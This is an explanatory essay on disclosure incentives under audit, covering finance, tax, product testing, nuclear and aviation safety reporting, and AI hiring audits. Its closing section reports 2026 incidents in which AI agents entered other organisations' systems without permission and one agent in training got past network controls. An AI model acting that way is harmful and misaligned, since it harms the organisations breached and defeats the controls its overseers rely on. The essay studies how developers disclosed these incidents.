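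The argument depends on managers being unable to lie. If they could, all five would claim to be worth $50 million and investors would ignore them. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* mentions audits and the threat of lawsuits as possible reasons why published figures are truthful. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* sets out further conditions. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, the seller must be able to pass it on at no cost, and both sides must interpret it in the same way.

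### When silence pays

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not help competitors. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Suppose that one in five managers does not know what his company is worth and cannot prove his ignorance. The chance that a manager knows the value and that it is, say, $10 million is then 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16. If informed managers of the $10 million and $20 million companies stay silent, investors will value a silent company at

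(0.2 × $30 million + 0.16 × $10 million + 0.16 × $20 million) ÷ (0.2 + 0.16 + 0.16) ≈ $20.8 million

Both managers therefore do better by staying silent, while the manager of the $30 million company still publishes. If only one manager in twenty had no figures, investors would value a silent company at about $14 million, and only the manager of the least valuable company would stay silent. A rule that makes companies keep audited records could lead them to publish more, because investors would no longer believe that a silent manager has no figures, though managers who can choose what to measure might respond by not collecting the figures.

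Unravelling can also stop because publishing is expensive. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the advantage that competitors gain from the information. If publishing costs $6 million, the $20 million company is worth $14 million after its manager publishes. If only he and the manager of the $10 million company stay silent, investors value his company at $15 million, the average of the two, so he does better by staying silent. An audit that makes claims believable can therefore reduce disclosure if it costs too much.

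Smith thinks the cost of disclosure explains managers' silence better than ignorance does when they clearly have the information, such as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file. Neither explanation fits profit forecasts well, since managers often publish bad news about profits. In the models, managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit for withholding bad news.

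### Audited accounts and profit forecasts

A company can add ten pages to its annual report without changing what any reader believes. Researchers can measure the amount of disclosure by counting forecasts or words, but to measure how informative it is, they have to check whether the statements were accurate or whether investors, lenders or regulators acted differently after reading them.

Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, measured both auditing and voluntary disclosure. Many US managers choose to publish profit forecasts. Investors cannot check a forecast when it appears, but they can later compare it with the profit in the audited accounts. Without an audit, a manager whose forecast was too high could adjust the reported profit to match. A thorough audit makes this harder, so managers have more reason to forecast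 honestly and investors have more reason to believe them.

Ball and colleagues found that companies that committed to higher audit fees published forecasts more often. These companies' forecasts were also more specific, timely and accurate, and investors reacted to them more strongly. In an earlier summary of the research, Ball and colleagues reported that further tests did not point to litigation risk as the explanation.

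The study's weakness is that it uses fees to measure how thoroughly auditors checked the accounts. An auditor may charge more because the company's business is complicated or because the auditor is well known. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, note that earlier research found mixed evidence on whether higher fees buy better audits. They try to separate the premium a particular auditor charges from other reasons for a high fee.

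Companies choose how much to spend on audits. Ball and colleagues argue that managers who intend to publish many forecasts pay for more checking so that investors will believe them. If so, forcing other companies to buy a more thorough audit might not make them disclose more. A follow-up study in 30 countries outside the United States, *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, found a similar association between audit spending and forecasts, but those companies also chose how much to spend.

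Ball and colleagues also warn against extending their result to non-financial disclosures. Readers can use next year's accounts to check a profit forecast, but not to check a claim that a factory treats its workers well or most of what an AI developer writes in a safety report.

### Tax reserves that attract the tax authority

Companies sometimes claim tax benefits that a tax authority might reject. Since 2007, US accounting rules have required them to disclose in their public accounts the reserves they hold against this risk. The published total combines all countries, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, could not tell how much of it concerned US tax.

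In 2010 the IRS introduced a form called Schedule UTP, short for "uncertain tax position". Companies must use it to list and describe every federal tax claim for which they have recorded a reserve in their audited accounts. They must also list any claim they expect to defend in court, even if they have recorded no reserve for it.

A company could avoid the form by no longer making doubtful claims, or by continuing to make them and persuading its financial auditor that they needed no reserve. Suppose a company saves $10 million with a doubtful deduction and holds a $4 million reserve in case the IRS objects. If it removes the reserve and keeps the deduction, its reported profit rises by $4 million and the IRS receives no description of the claim, but the company still owes just as much if it loses the dispute.

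Towery, in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, used confidential tax returns to test whether companies claimed fewer tax benefits or only reported lower tax reserves once they had to list uncertain tax claims on an IRS form. The form applied to companies with at least $100 million in assets from 2010 and to smaller ones from 2012, so Towery could compare the two groups between 2007 and 2011. After the form took effect, companies reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Reserves fell further at companies the IRS audits continually, whose listed claims were the most likely to be examined. The published version, *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting* (Towery, 2017), adds that the fall was concentrated among multinationals and companies that had held larger reserves.

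Other data are consistent with this. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* found that, between 2008 and 2013, companies reported less uncertain tax benefit after Schedule UTP was introduced, but the rate of tax they paid in cash did not change. About half of the companies that filed the form listed only one claim, which Strategic Finance, an accountants' magazine, called surprising because companies' reserves typically equal 1 to 2 percent of their assets.

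A lower reserve can be just as informative, however. Wu (2022) found that companies had been setting aside too much before 2010 and that their reserves became more accurate afterwards. Analysts also forecast companies' tax rates more accurately. Wu judged the reserves by how accurate and useful they were, whereas Towery compared their size with the tax benefits companies claimed.

The findings could both be right if some companies corrected excessive reserves while others removed reserves they still needed. A company that cuts a reserve from $4 million to $1 million still has to list the claim on the form, so only companies that removed the whole reserve avoided listing it. If companies had only been correcting mistakes, it is unclear why continual IRS audits would have made the fall in reserves larger. Researchers could learn more from data on individual claims, including whether the IRS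 later rejected those without a reserve.

### Critical audit matters

US audit reports used to consist mostly of standard wording and a short opinion. In 2017 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, adopted a rule that requires auditors to describe "critical audit matters". These are the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgements, such as how much a struggling subsidiary is worth. Auditors of large companies began to report them in 2019. In the first year, a report typically described one or two matters in about 675 words, according to *Re: Interim Analysis No. 2020-01* (2020), a letter from researchers to the PCAOB.

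*What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses a critical audit matter that EY reported in its audit of Meta. Meta had set up a venture with financial partners to build an AI data centre in Louisiana, and had to decide whether the venture's assets and debts belonged on its own balance sheet. This depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affected the venture's results. Investors could not check Meta's conclusion because the contracts were not public, but EY had read them and described how it tested that conclusion. A PCAOB advisory group of investors chose EY's description as one of the three most useful of 2025. Usvyatsky, who had nominated it, still objected that EY did not explain what roles Meta and its partners played in decisions. She adds that many other descriptions use generic language and repeat much the same account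 of the auditor's work every year.

The rule applies to auditors, but companies also changed what they wrote. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters*, used a difference-in-differences design and found significant changes in the footnotes that the auditors' descriptions referred to. Managers seem to have revised the passages they expected people to read more closely, perhaps to explain a difficult estimate better or to avoid contradicting the auditor's account.

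Burke and colleagues also examined the stock market's reaction, because changes in the text cannot show whether readers learned anything. On average, the auditors' descriptions gave the market no additional information. They then predicted which matters an auditor was likely to raise at each company, and found limited evidence that investors reacted negatively to unexpected ones. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* suggests that the descriptions often repeat what investors already know.

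### Whether anyone learns from the auditor's descriptions

An auditor's description of a difficulty may be useful to lenders even if share prices don't react to it. *Critical Audit Matters and the Design of Financial Covenants in Debt Contracts* (2026) examined US loans made between 2019 and 2023. Lenders often include covenants, conditions the borrower must meet, such as maintaining a minimum level of profit or capital. Loans were more likely to have covenants about performance if the auditor had described a difficulty with the company's performance, and more likely to have covenants about capital if the difficulty was with capital. Lenders may have learned of the problem from the audit report, but they can also question borrowers directly and might have asked for the same terms anyway.

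Regulators seem to worry about the same matters as auditors. *Critical Audit Matters and SEC Filing Review* (2026) found that companies whose auditors expressed more uncertainty were more likely to receive a letter from the US securities regulator about a related issue. This is good evidence that the auditors' descriptions identify real problems, but weaker evidence that they tell investors anything new, because the auditor and the regulator could both have noticed the problem in the company's accounts.

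Investors may also misread auditors' descriptions of critical audit matters. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) studied the first large companies whose auditors had to include these descriptions, and found that longer or more detailed ones were associated with more volatile share prices. The paper considers whether investors wrongly took a thorough description as a sign of a risky company. But the companies with the most to describe may really have been riskier. The reports also appeared between July 2019 and May 2020, so some coincided with the market turmoil of the early pandemic.

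Simpler wording can also make a description more informative without making it longer. In an experiment with 400 investors, described in the American Accounting Association's *2025 AAA Annual Meeting* (2025), it helped those with less financial knowledge understand the matter.

Auditors have meanwhile written less about critical audit matters. A study by professors at the University of San Diego and Bucknell University, reported by CFO Dive, found that auditors of large companies cut back their descriptions significantly in the second year, after evidence emerged that investors read longer ones as a sign of risk. *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (2026) reports that the number of matters has fallen since the rule began. An auditor has a reason to write less if a client complains that a frank description hurt its share price. But auditors may also have become more confident about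 which matters they could leave out, and dropping routine ones could make reports more useful. The investors on the advisory group do not seem satisfied. *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026) reports that they asked for better descriptions and considered those in British audit reports superior.

The rule could also have made companies more guarded with their auditors, since what they discuss may now appear in public. In their own interim analysis, PCAOB staff found no sign that the rule had inhibited communication between auditors and audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit. Auditors also did not take longer to issue their reports. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that 90 percent of the more than 250 audit committee chairs interviewed in 2025 said they discussed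 critical audit matters with their auditors. These interviews are weak evidence of candour, because chairs have little reason to tell their auditors' regulator that they hold things back.

### Changing the business to suit the description

Managers who dislike what an auditor will publish can change the activity itself. In *The Effect of Increased Audit Disclosure on Managers' Real Operating Decisions*, Bentley, Lambert and Wang (2020) tested this in several experiments. In one setting, participants decided whether to issue a loan that would make a loan portfolio safer or riskier. In another, they chose whether to hedge against changes in a commodity's price or speculate on them. An airline hedges, for example, if it agrees today on a price for next year's fuel.

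Bentley and colleagues expected a published description to affect a manager in two ways. It draws attention to a complicated decision, which he would rather avoid. It also implies that the auditor has examined the decision and accepted how the company accounted for it, which gives the manager some protection if the decision goes badly. They expected this protection to be worth more for a risky choice than for a safe one:

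change in an activity's appeal = value of the auditor's implied support − cost of the attention

Suppose a manager would pay $300 to avoid the attention, whether the company hedges or speculates, but values the auditor's support at $100 for a hedge and $250 for speculation. The description makes the hedge $200 less attractive and speculation only $50 less attractive. A manager who only slightly preferred to hedge might then leave the company exposed to fuel prices, or even speculate.

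As predicted, a critical audit matter reduced risk-lowering activities more than risk-raising ones. A rule meant only to inform investors could therefore leave their company with more risk, even though each manager was trying to avoid unwelcome attention. Experiments cannot show how often this happens in practice, where an airline has to pay its fuel bill and its lenders may insist on hedging whatever the auditor writes.

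## How audit changes what organisations test, record and tell their auditors

Managers who want to keep an unwelcome fact from an auditor can avoid finding it out, leave it unrecorded, or withhold it when the auditor asks. The first option is the safest for them, because auditors can usually read whatever records exist but can seldom make an organisation carry out a study it doesn't want.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

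Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller may decline to test a product because the law would force him to disclose the result. Suppose an electric heater that never starts a fire is worth $100 to buyers. Depending on its design, a heater causes an average of $0, $20 or $40 of fire damage, with equal probability. Nobody knows the figure for a design until its maker tests it, so an untested heater is worth $80.

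If makers must disclose every test result, buyers know that a silent maker has not tested, and they pay him $80. If he tested, he could charge $100, $80 or $60 depending on the result, which also averages $80. Testing gains him nothing on average, so even a small fee or a slight dislike of risk would deter him.

If disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, buyers suspect that a silent maker has tested his heater and is hiding the result. By the unravelling argument, they end up assuming the worst and pay only $60, so the maker tests to avoid that suspicion.

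Matthews and Postlewaite assumed testing costs nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost differ between firms, so buyers can no longer be sure a silent firm is hiding a bad result. Suppose testing is too expensive for half of the heater makers, and the other half all test. Those who get the worst result stay silent. A silent maker is then three times as likely to be untested as to be hiding the worst result, so buyers expect $25 of damage and pay $75.

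| | Price without a test | Average price with a test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| No duty, testing free | $60 | $80 | $20 |
| No duty, testing too expensive for half | $75 | $85 | $10 |

More manufacturers test their products when they are allowed to keep the results private. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

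### When the duty helps

More testing does not necessarily leave buyers better off. In the last row of the table, a buyer may pay $75 for a heater that its maker knows is worth only $60. A duty to disclose gives buyers everything the firms know, but the firms know less because they test less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which one is.

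In their model, a firm under the duty to disclose still has some incentive to test, because knowing how dangerous its product is lets it set a more profitable price. But the firm usually gains only part of the information's value to society. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains exactly half. A test that costs $600,000 and is worth $1 million to society would then bring the firm $500,000, so it would not test. Without the duty it might test, but it would publish only a favourable result.

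These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- **The firm starts out ignorant.** Before testing, it knows no more about the danger than its customers do.
- **The firm cannot prove its ignorance.** Polinsky and Shavell assume that even an independent auditor could not certify that a firm had never tested, because he could not discover everything it knew. They assume that the state can find out, at least some of the time, since it can compel testimony under oath.
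- **The firm does not pay for the harm.** If it must compensate every victim, customers no longer need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If it pays only when it has been careless in making the product, the original conclusions still hold.
- **Nobody orders the test.** A government that could regulate testing perfectly could demand disclosure without discouraging anyone. Actual rules are narrow. US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

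*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) made a stronger case for a duty to disclose where a buyer can use the information to prevent damage. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) illustrates the problem with a house that may have water beneath its foundations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one house in ten has this problem. The water will do $50,000 of damage if nobody knows about it, but a buyer who knows can prevent that for $10,000. A survey costs $3,000.

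Without a survey, buyers deduct $5,000 from the price for the risk. With a survey that the seller must disclose, they deduct $10,000 in one case out of ten, or $1,000 on average. The survey costs the seller $3,000 and saves him $4,000, so he orders it, which is also the best outcome for society. If he could hide bad news, he might still pay for a survey in the hope of a clean result, but the extra testing would be wasted because the buyer wouldn't learn of the water in time to act. Shavell reached a different conclusion for buyers, because an oil company that had to tell a farmer what lay under his field before making an offer would have little reason to look.

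Shavell's result holds only if the seller knows no more than the buyer beforehand, and Bar-Gill and Porat show what can happen when the seller knows more. Suppose the cellar has been damp for years and the seller puts the chance of water at 50 percent. A survey would now cost him $3,000 plus an average deduction of $5,000. If he stays silent and buyers still think his house is an average one, he loses only $5,000, so he skips the survey even though it would save society a net $17,000. Buyers may eventually notice that unworried sellers have surveys and become suspicious of those who don't, but until then the sellers with the most reason to suspect a problem also have the most reason not to investigate it.

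An auditor who can read every study but cannot require new ones creates much the same incentive as a duty to disclose. Auditors routinely ask organisations whether they investigated, and Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a right to keep silent is of little use if the other side may ask that question and the law requires a truthful answer.

An organisation that does test can also choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who can hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced no result. Buyers assume a certain quality when a seller reports nothing, and the seller gains by showing anything better, so he chooses a test that certifies little more than that assumed quality. Simple pass/fail tests with a low pass mark are therefore likely to dominate the market. The paper finds that a regulator could make prices more informative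 by raising the pass mark, and that fewer sellers would then spend money on tests.

### Lead paint in American homes

Since 1996, US home sellers and landlords have had to disclose any lead paint they know of, but they do not have to test for it, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Anyone who withholds the required information can be sued for three times the damage. The campaign group EDF argues that owners have little or no incentive to look for lead, and that the market for lead-safe homes that Congress hoped for never appeared.

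The rule seems to have done some good anyway. Using a difference-in-differences design, Zhao (2017), in *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health*, found that landlords removed or contained more lead after the rule took effect, and that children in rented homes had less lead in their blood. Some families with children also moved to safer homes. So a duty to disclose can protect people even if it gives owners a reason not to test, perhaps because it prompts tenants to ask questions or makes owners repair hazards they already know about. The study does not show how many owners avoided testing because of the rule.

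### Tax papers that a company must show its auditor

Organisations have to create some records because their auditors demand them. To get a clean opinion on its accounts, a company must show how it calculated its tax reserves. This requires a list of its most doubtful tax claims, which the tax authority would also like to see.

In 2001 Textron, an American industrial and financial group, took part in nine leasing transactions of a type that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers abusive, according to Faegre Drinker's *The First Circuit Gets It Wrong in Textron* (2009). The IRS demanded the papers behind the company's reserves, which included its lawyers' estimates of the odds of winning each dispute. Textron had shown these papers to its outside auditor but refused to give them to the IRS, citing the work product doctrine, which lets a party to a legal dispute withhold documents prepared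 for litigation.

A panel of three appeal judges first sided with Textron on the main point. vLex's *Textron Decision Deems Tax Accrual Workpapers Protected Work-Product* explains that the panel left open whether the company had lost its protection if the auditor's own papers reflected the same analysis. In August 2009 the full court reversed the decision by three votes to two. Judge Boudin (2009), who had dissented from the panel, wrote for the majority. He held that the company had prepared the papers because securities law and audit rules required them, not for use in court. In a passage quoted by Mondaq, he wrote that how far the protection extends "turns on a balancing of policy concerns rather than application of abstract logic".

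Critics feared that lawyers would stop putting frank doubts on paper, leaving both the auditor and the IRS less well informed. The majority answered that companies would go on preparing careful papers because they had to. The US Supreme Court had used a similar argument in 1984, when it refused to shield an accounting firm's own tax papers from the IRS. It reasoned that a sensible company would not risk a qualified audit opinion to protect a questionable tax claim.

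That argument is convincing about whether the papers will exist, but less so about what they will contain. A company has to justify a $4 million reserve, but its lawyer can write two cautious pages and explain the real weakness by phone. Neither side in the case had data on how often this happens. Faegre Drinker called the majority's opinion "poorly reasoned", though law firms that advise taxpayers have an interest in the outcome.

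Later decisions made it less risky for companies to talk to their auditors. In 2010 another federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up protection for its legal analysis by showing it to its auditor. The same year the IRS said it would not treat a document as unprotected just because a company had given it to a financial auditor. Companies report uncertain tax claims to the IRS on a form called Schedule UTP, but they do not have to state the size of the reserve or the odds of winning. The IRS therefore learns which claims are uncertain, but the company can usually keep its own assessment of them private.

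### Privileges for environmental self-audits

A factory that hires consultants to look for breaches of environmental law receives a written record of the breaches they find. In 1993 Oregon made such reports privileged, so opponents could not normally use them as evidence. More than twenty states passed laws to encourage self-audits during the 1990s. A typical privilege lapses if the company fails to correct the problem promptly or uses the privilege to conceal fraud, and it does not cover measurements that the law requires. Some states also gave immunity from penalties to companies that report the breaches they find.

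A privilege lets a company investigate and keep the report to itself, while immunity protects the company only if it tells the regulator what it found. Supporters of the privilege argue, as in the heater example, that a company that cannot keep a bad result private may not look for one. The EPA opposed these privileges because they could hide evidence of serious pollution. A survey published by the National Conference of State Legislatures in 1998 found that the state laws had no measurable effect on how much companies audited themselves. Companies may have had other reasons to audit, such as fear of accidents or pressure from insurers.

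### Meta's research after the leaks of 2021

Companies may fear a leak as much as an audit. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal* and the US authorities. Some described the company's own research on teenagers. In one slide, its researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the newspaper had misrepresented small studies meant for internal discussion. It also restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety that many employees had been able to read.

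In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported allegations by current and former employees that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, and sometimes block, research on the safety of children using its virtual reality products. According to documents that these employees gave to Congress, lawyers advised researchers to avoid sensitive subjects or to involve lawyers so that the work would be legally privileged. One researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother. Two former researchers repeated the main allegations before a Senate subcommittee.

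Meta denied suppressing research. Its spokeswoman said that critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including the safety of young people. She also said that privacy law could require the company to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

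If the allegations are true, Meta's reaction resembles that of the heater makers who stop testing when they can no longer keep the results private. The number of approved studies cannot show whether the allegations are true, because it leaves out studies that researchers dropped or never proposed and does not reveal what lawyers removed from the rest. Some of the reported reluctance also began before the leak. In a court filing made public in November 2025, US school districts alleged that in 2020 the company had stopped a study in which people felt less depressed and anxious after a week without Facebook. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed.

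No auditor had uncovered any of this research. Auditors normally work under agreed rules about what they may publish, and can hear the company's explanation before publishing. A leak gives the company neither protection, so the Meta case is weak evidence of how companies respond to audit. It is more relevant to audits whose findings are likely to reach the press or a court.

### Examiners who promise confidentiality

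Some examiners try to get franker answers by promising confidentiality. US bank supervisors can invoke the bank examination privilege, which courts developed to keep supervisors' opinions and recommendations, and banks' replies, from being used in lawsuits. The privilege does not cover facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. A federal appeals court explained in 1992 that supervision involves constant informal conversation, which would suffer if either side feared publication. Separate rules forbid banks to reveal their supervisory ratings.

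Nobody has compared otherwise similar banks with and without the privilege, so the claim that it makes bankers more candid is largely a matter of belief. Confidentiality alone is not enough. The Bank of Italy also keeps its inspection reports confidential, yet its surprise inspections led banks to admit losses they had been concealing. Bankers may be more afraid of the supervisor's powers than of anyone who would read a published report.

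After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which examines plants but has no official powers. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other plants spends a couple of weeks watching how a plant operates. The owner receives a detailed report and a grade, but the public sees neither.

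The title of Joseph Rees's study of the system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the owners' belief that a serious accident at one plant could close every plant, which gave each owner a reason to care how the others behaved. INPO revealed the grades at private meetings of chief executives, so a badly run plant embarrassed the executive responsible in front of peers whose opinion he valued. But INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the company's board until its leaders left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator's backing.

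In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and by the early 2000s the figure was around 90 percent. Unplanned emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO's effect on these improvements is hard to isolate because it examined every plant, which left researchers no comparison group, and because the government tightened its own rules over the same years. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that selling plants to competing private companies improved their operation by about 10 percent, which suggests that some of the later gains did not come from peer review.

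The Aviation Safety Reporting System publishes much of what people report to it but withholds their names. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports.

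Pilots, controllers and mechanics now report incidents to NASA, which removes the names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation authority also waives any fine or suspension for a violation if it was unintentional, the person reports it within ten days, and they have committed no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. That many reports is evidence that people use the system, but not of how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but partly because airliners now carry equipment that warns pilots of high ground, which the authority made compulsory after the same crash. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

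Reporting depends on fear as well as trust. In 1987 Michal Tamuz found that reporting increased after the authority's computers began detecting when aircraft flew too close together. A pilot who thought a computer had already recorded his mistake had more reason to report it and claim immunity.

### Confessing to the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA's Audit Policy of 1995 provides the best evidence against the idea that fear of publicity and punishment makes organisations admit less under closer scrutiny. It offers lower penalties to companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. The EPA can waive the entire part of the penalty that is based on the violation's seriousness, and FindLaw's *Failure to Disclose Lead-Based Paint Hazards in Residential Housing* notes that this also applies to owners who report breaches of the lead rules. The company may still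 have to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the law. The policy does not cover repeat offences or violations that caused serious harm, and it does not promise secrecy.

A company that thinks only of money will confess if

cost of confessing < probability of detection × penalty if caught

If disclosing a violation costs a company $8,000 in legal work and being caught brings a $100,000 penalty, staying silent has the lower expected cost when the company estimates a 5 percent chance of detection, because the expected penalty is $5,000. At 20 percent, the expected penalty is $20,000, so disclosing costs less. This comparison excludes repairs, on the assumption that the company will have to make them sooner or later.

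*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to do so in states that gave immunity for disclosed violations. Scrutiny and leniency therefore both encouraged self-reporting, as the condition predicts. However, facilities with many violations probably attract more inspections and also have more to report.

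Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies admitted were typically less serious than those the EPA discovered itself, and often concerned missing reports or records. A company may admit to filing a form late to look cooperative, without disclosing a leaking tank.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined what happened after facilities confessed. Regulators inspected them less often, yet the facilities improved both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. This suggests that the confessions were not just a way to get rid of inspectors, although managers who had already decided to clean up may have been the most willing to confess.

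*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same pair, found that companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Companies with poor records, and those that promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, were less likely to follow through. The prospect of inspection, whether or not companies make a promise, seems to work better than threatening them into making one.

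### What confidentiality hides from the public

The EPA results weaken the claim that people will be candid only in private, which is needed to justify the considerable drawbacks of confidentiality. They do not prove that confidentiality is useless, because a factory that reports a missing form knows roughly what it will cost, whereas a bank that publicly admits a serious weakness could lose its depositors within days.

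Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its customers and shareholders could not see them. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, having learned of the bank's weakness mainly from its hurried attempt to raise capital. Publishing the findings earlier might have made managers act sooner, or might only have started the run earlier. Either way, because the findings were secret, nobody outside could ask why so many remained open, which protected the supervisors as well as the bank.

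INPO's critics raised the same objection about nuclear plants. A public interest group spent years trying to obtain reports that INPO had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the group, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering such information if the government released it. Ten years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Both INPO and government inspectors had examined the plant while the damage was growing. People living nearby could not have known whether INPO's private reports had warned of poor maintenance or missed it.

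An examiner can limit this loss to the public by hiding only what would deter people from speaking. Pilots need to know that an approach chart is misleading, but not who misread it, so the aviation reports can omit names with little loss to the public. Removing the name of a bank or a reactor would be less useful, because its customers or neighbours need to know which one is in trouble. Delay may be a better compromise in those cases. A bank supervisor could publish its findings after two or three years, when they can no longer start a run but can still show whether the supervisor noticed the problem and made the bank correct it.

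## How AI developers have behaved under outside evaluation

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require outside bias audits of commercial AI systems, so it gives the earliest evidence of how organisations respond to a compulsory AI audit. Unlike banks, which cannot decide for themselves whether they need a supervisor, employers can largely decide whether the law applies to them.

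### Hiring software in New York City

The law covers software that scores or ranks people applying for a job or a promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share selected in the group chosen most often

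If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish 0.75 and keep using the software. However, a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may do well on this test, or employers with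 worse results may have concluded that the law did not cover them. Job applicants are like the investors in Dye's model, who could not tell whether a silent manager had bad news or no news.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring software. The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such software. Few complaints were to be expected, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Some of those may turn out to be lawful, but employers had little reason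 to expect a penalty.

### How the public learned of the incidents of 2026

Outside evaluation of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, has mostly been voluntary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests for behaviours such as deception and evading oversight. Those tests examined models, but in 2026 the companies' own conduct came under scrutiny after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) repeatedly entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

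| Incident | When the company knew | When the company disclosed it | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Later in July | The victim, on 16 July |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests, from April | Unclear | 30 July | The company |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | Unclear | About 9 September | The company |
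| OpenAI agents probed US government sites during the summer | Unclear | By 25 September | The company |
| An OpenAI agent in training got past network controls, 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | The company |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported the first break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI could not have admitted its probable role on 16 July because it had not yet discovered it, but it is not reassuring that Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

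Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its first three breaches about two weeks later. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), the misconfigured tests dated back to April. A three-month gap may mean that a company kept quiet or that nobody had looked, and the dates alone cannot show which.

Models from Google and Meta were involved in incidents too, though it is unclear when either company first knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* mentions the incidents involving Google's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the attack on Hugging Face. Short and Toffel found a similar pattern among polluting factories, which were more likely to report their own violations after an inspection.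 AI developers may have disclosed incidents because they expected outsiders to discover them anyway. They may also have started to search their own records and found more incidents.

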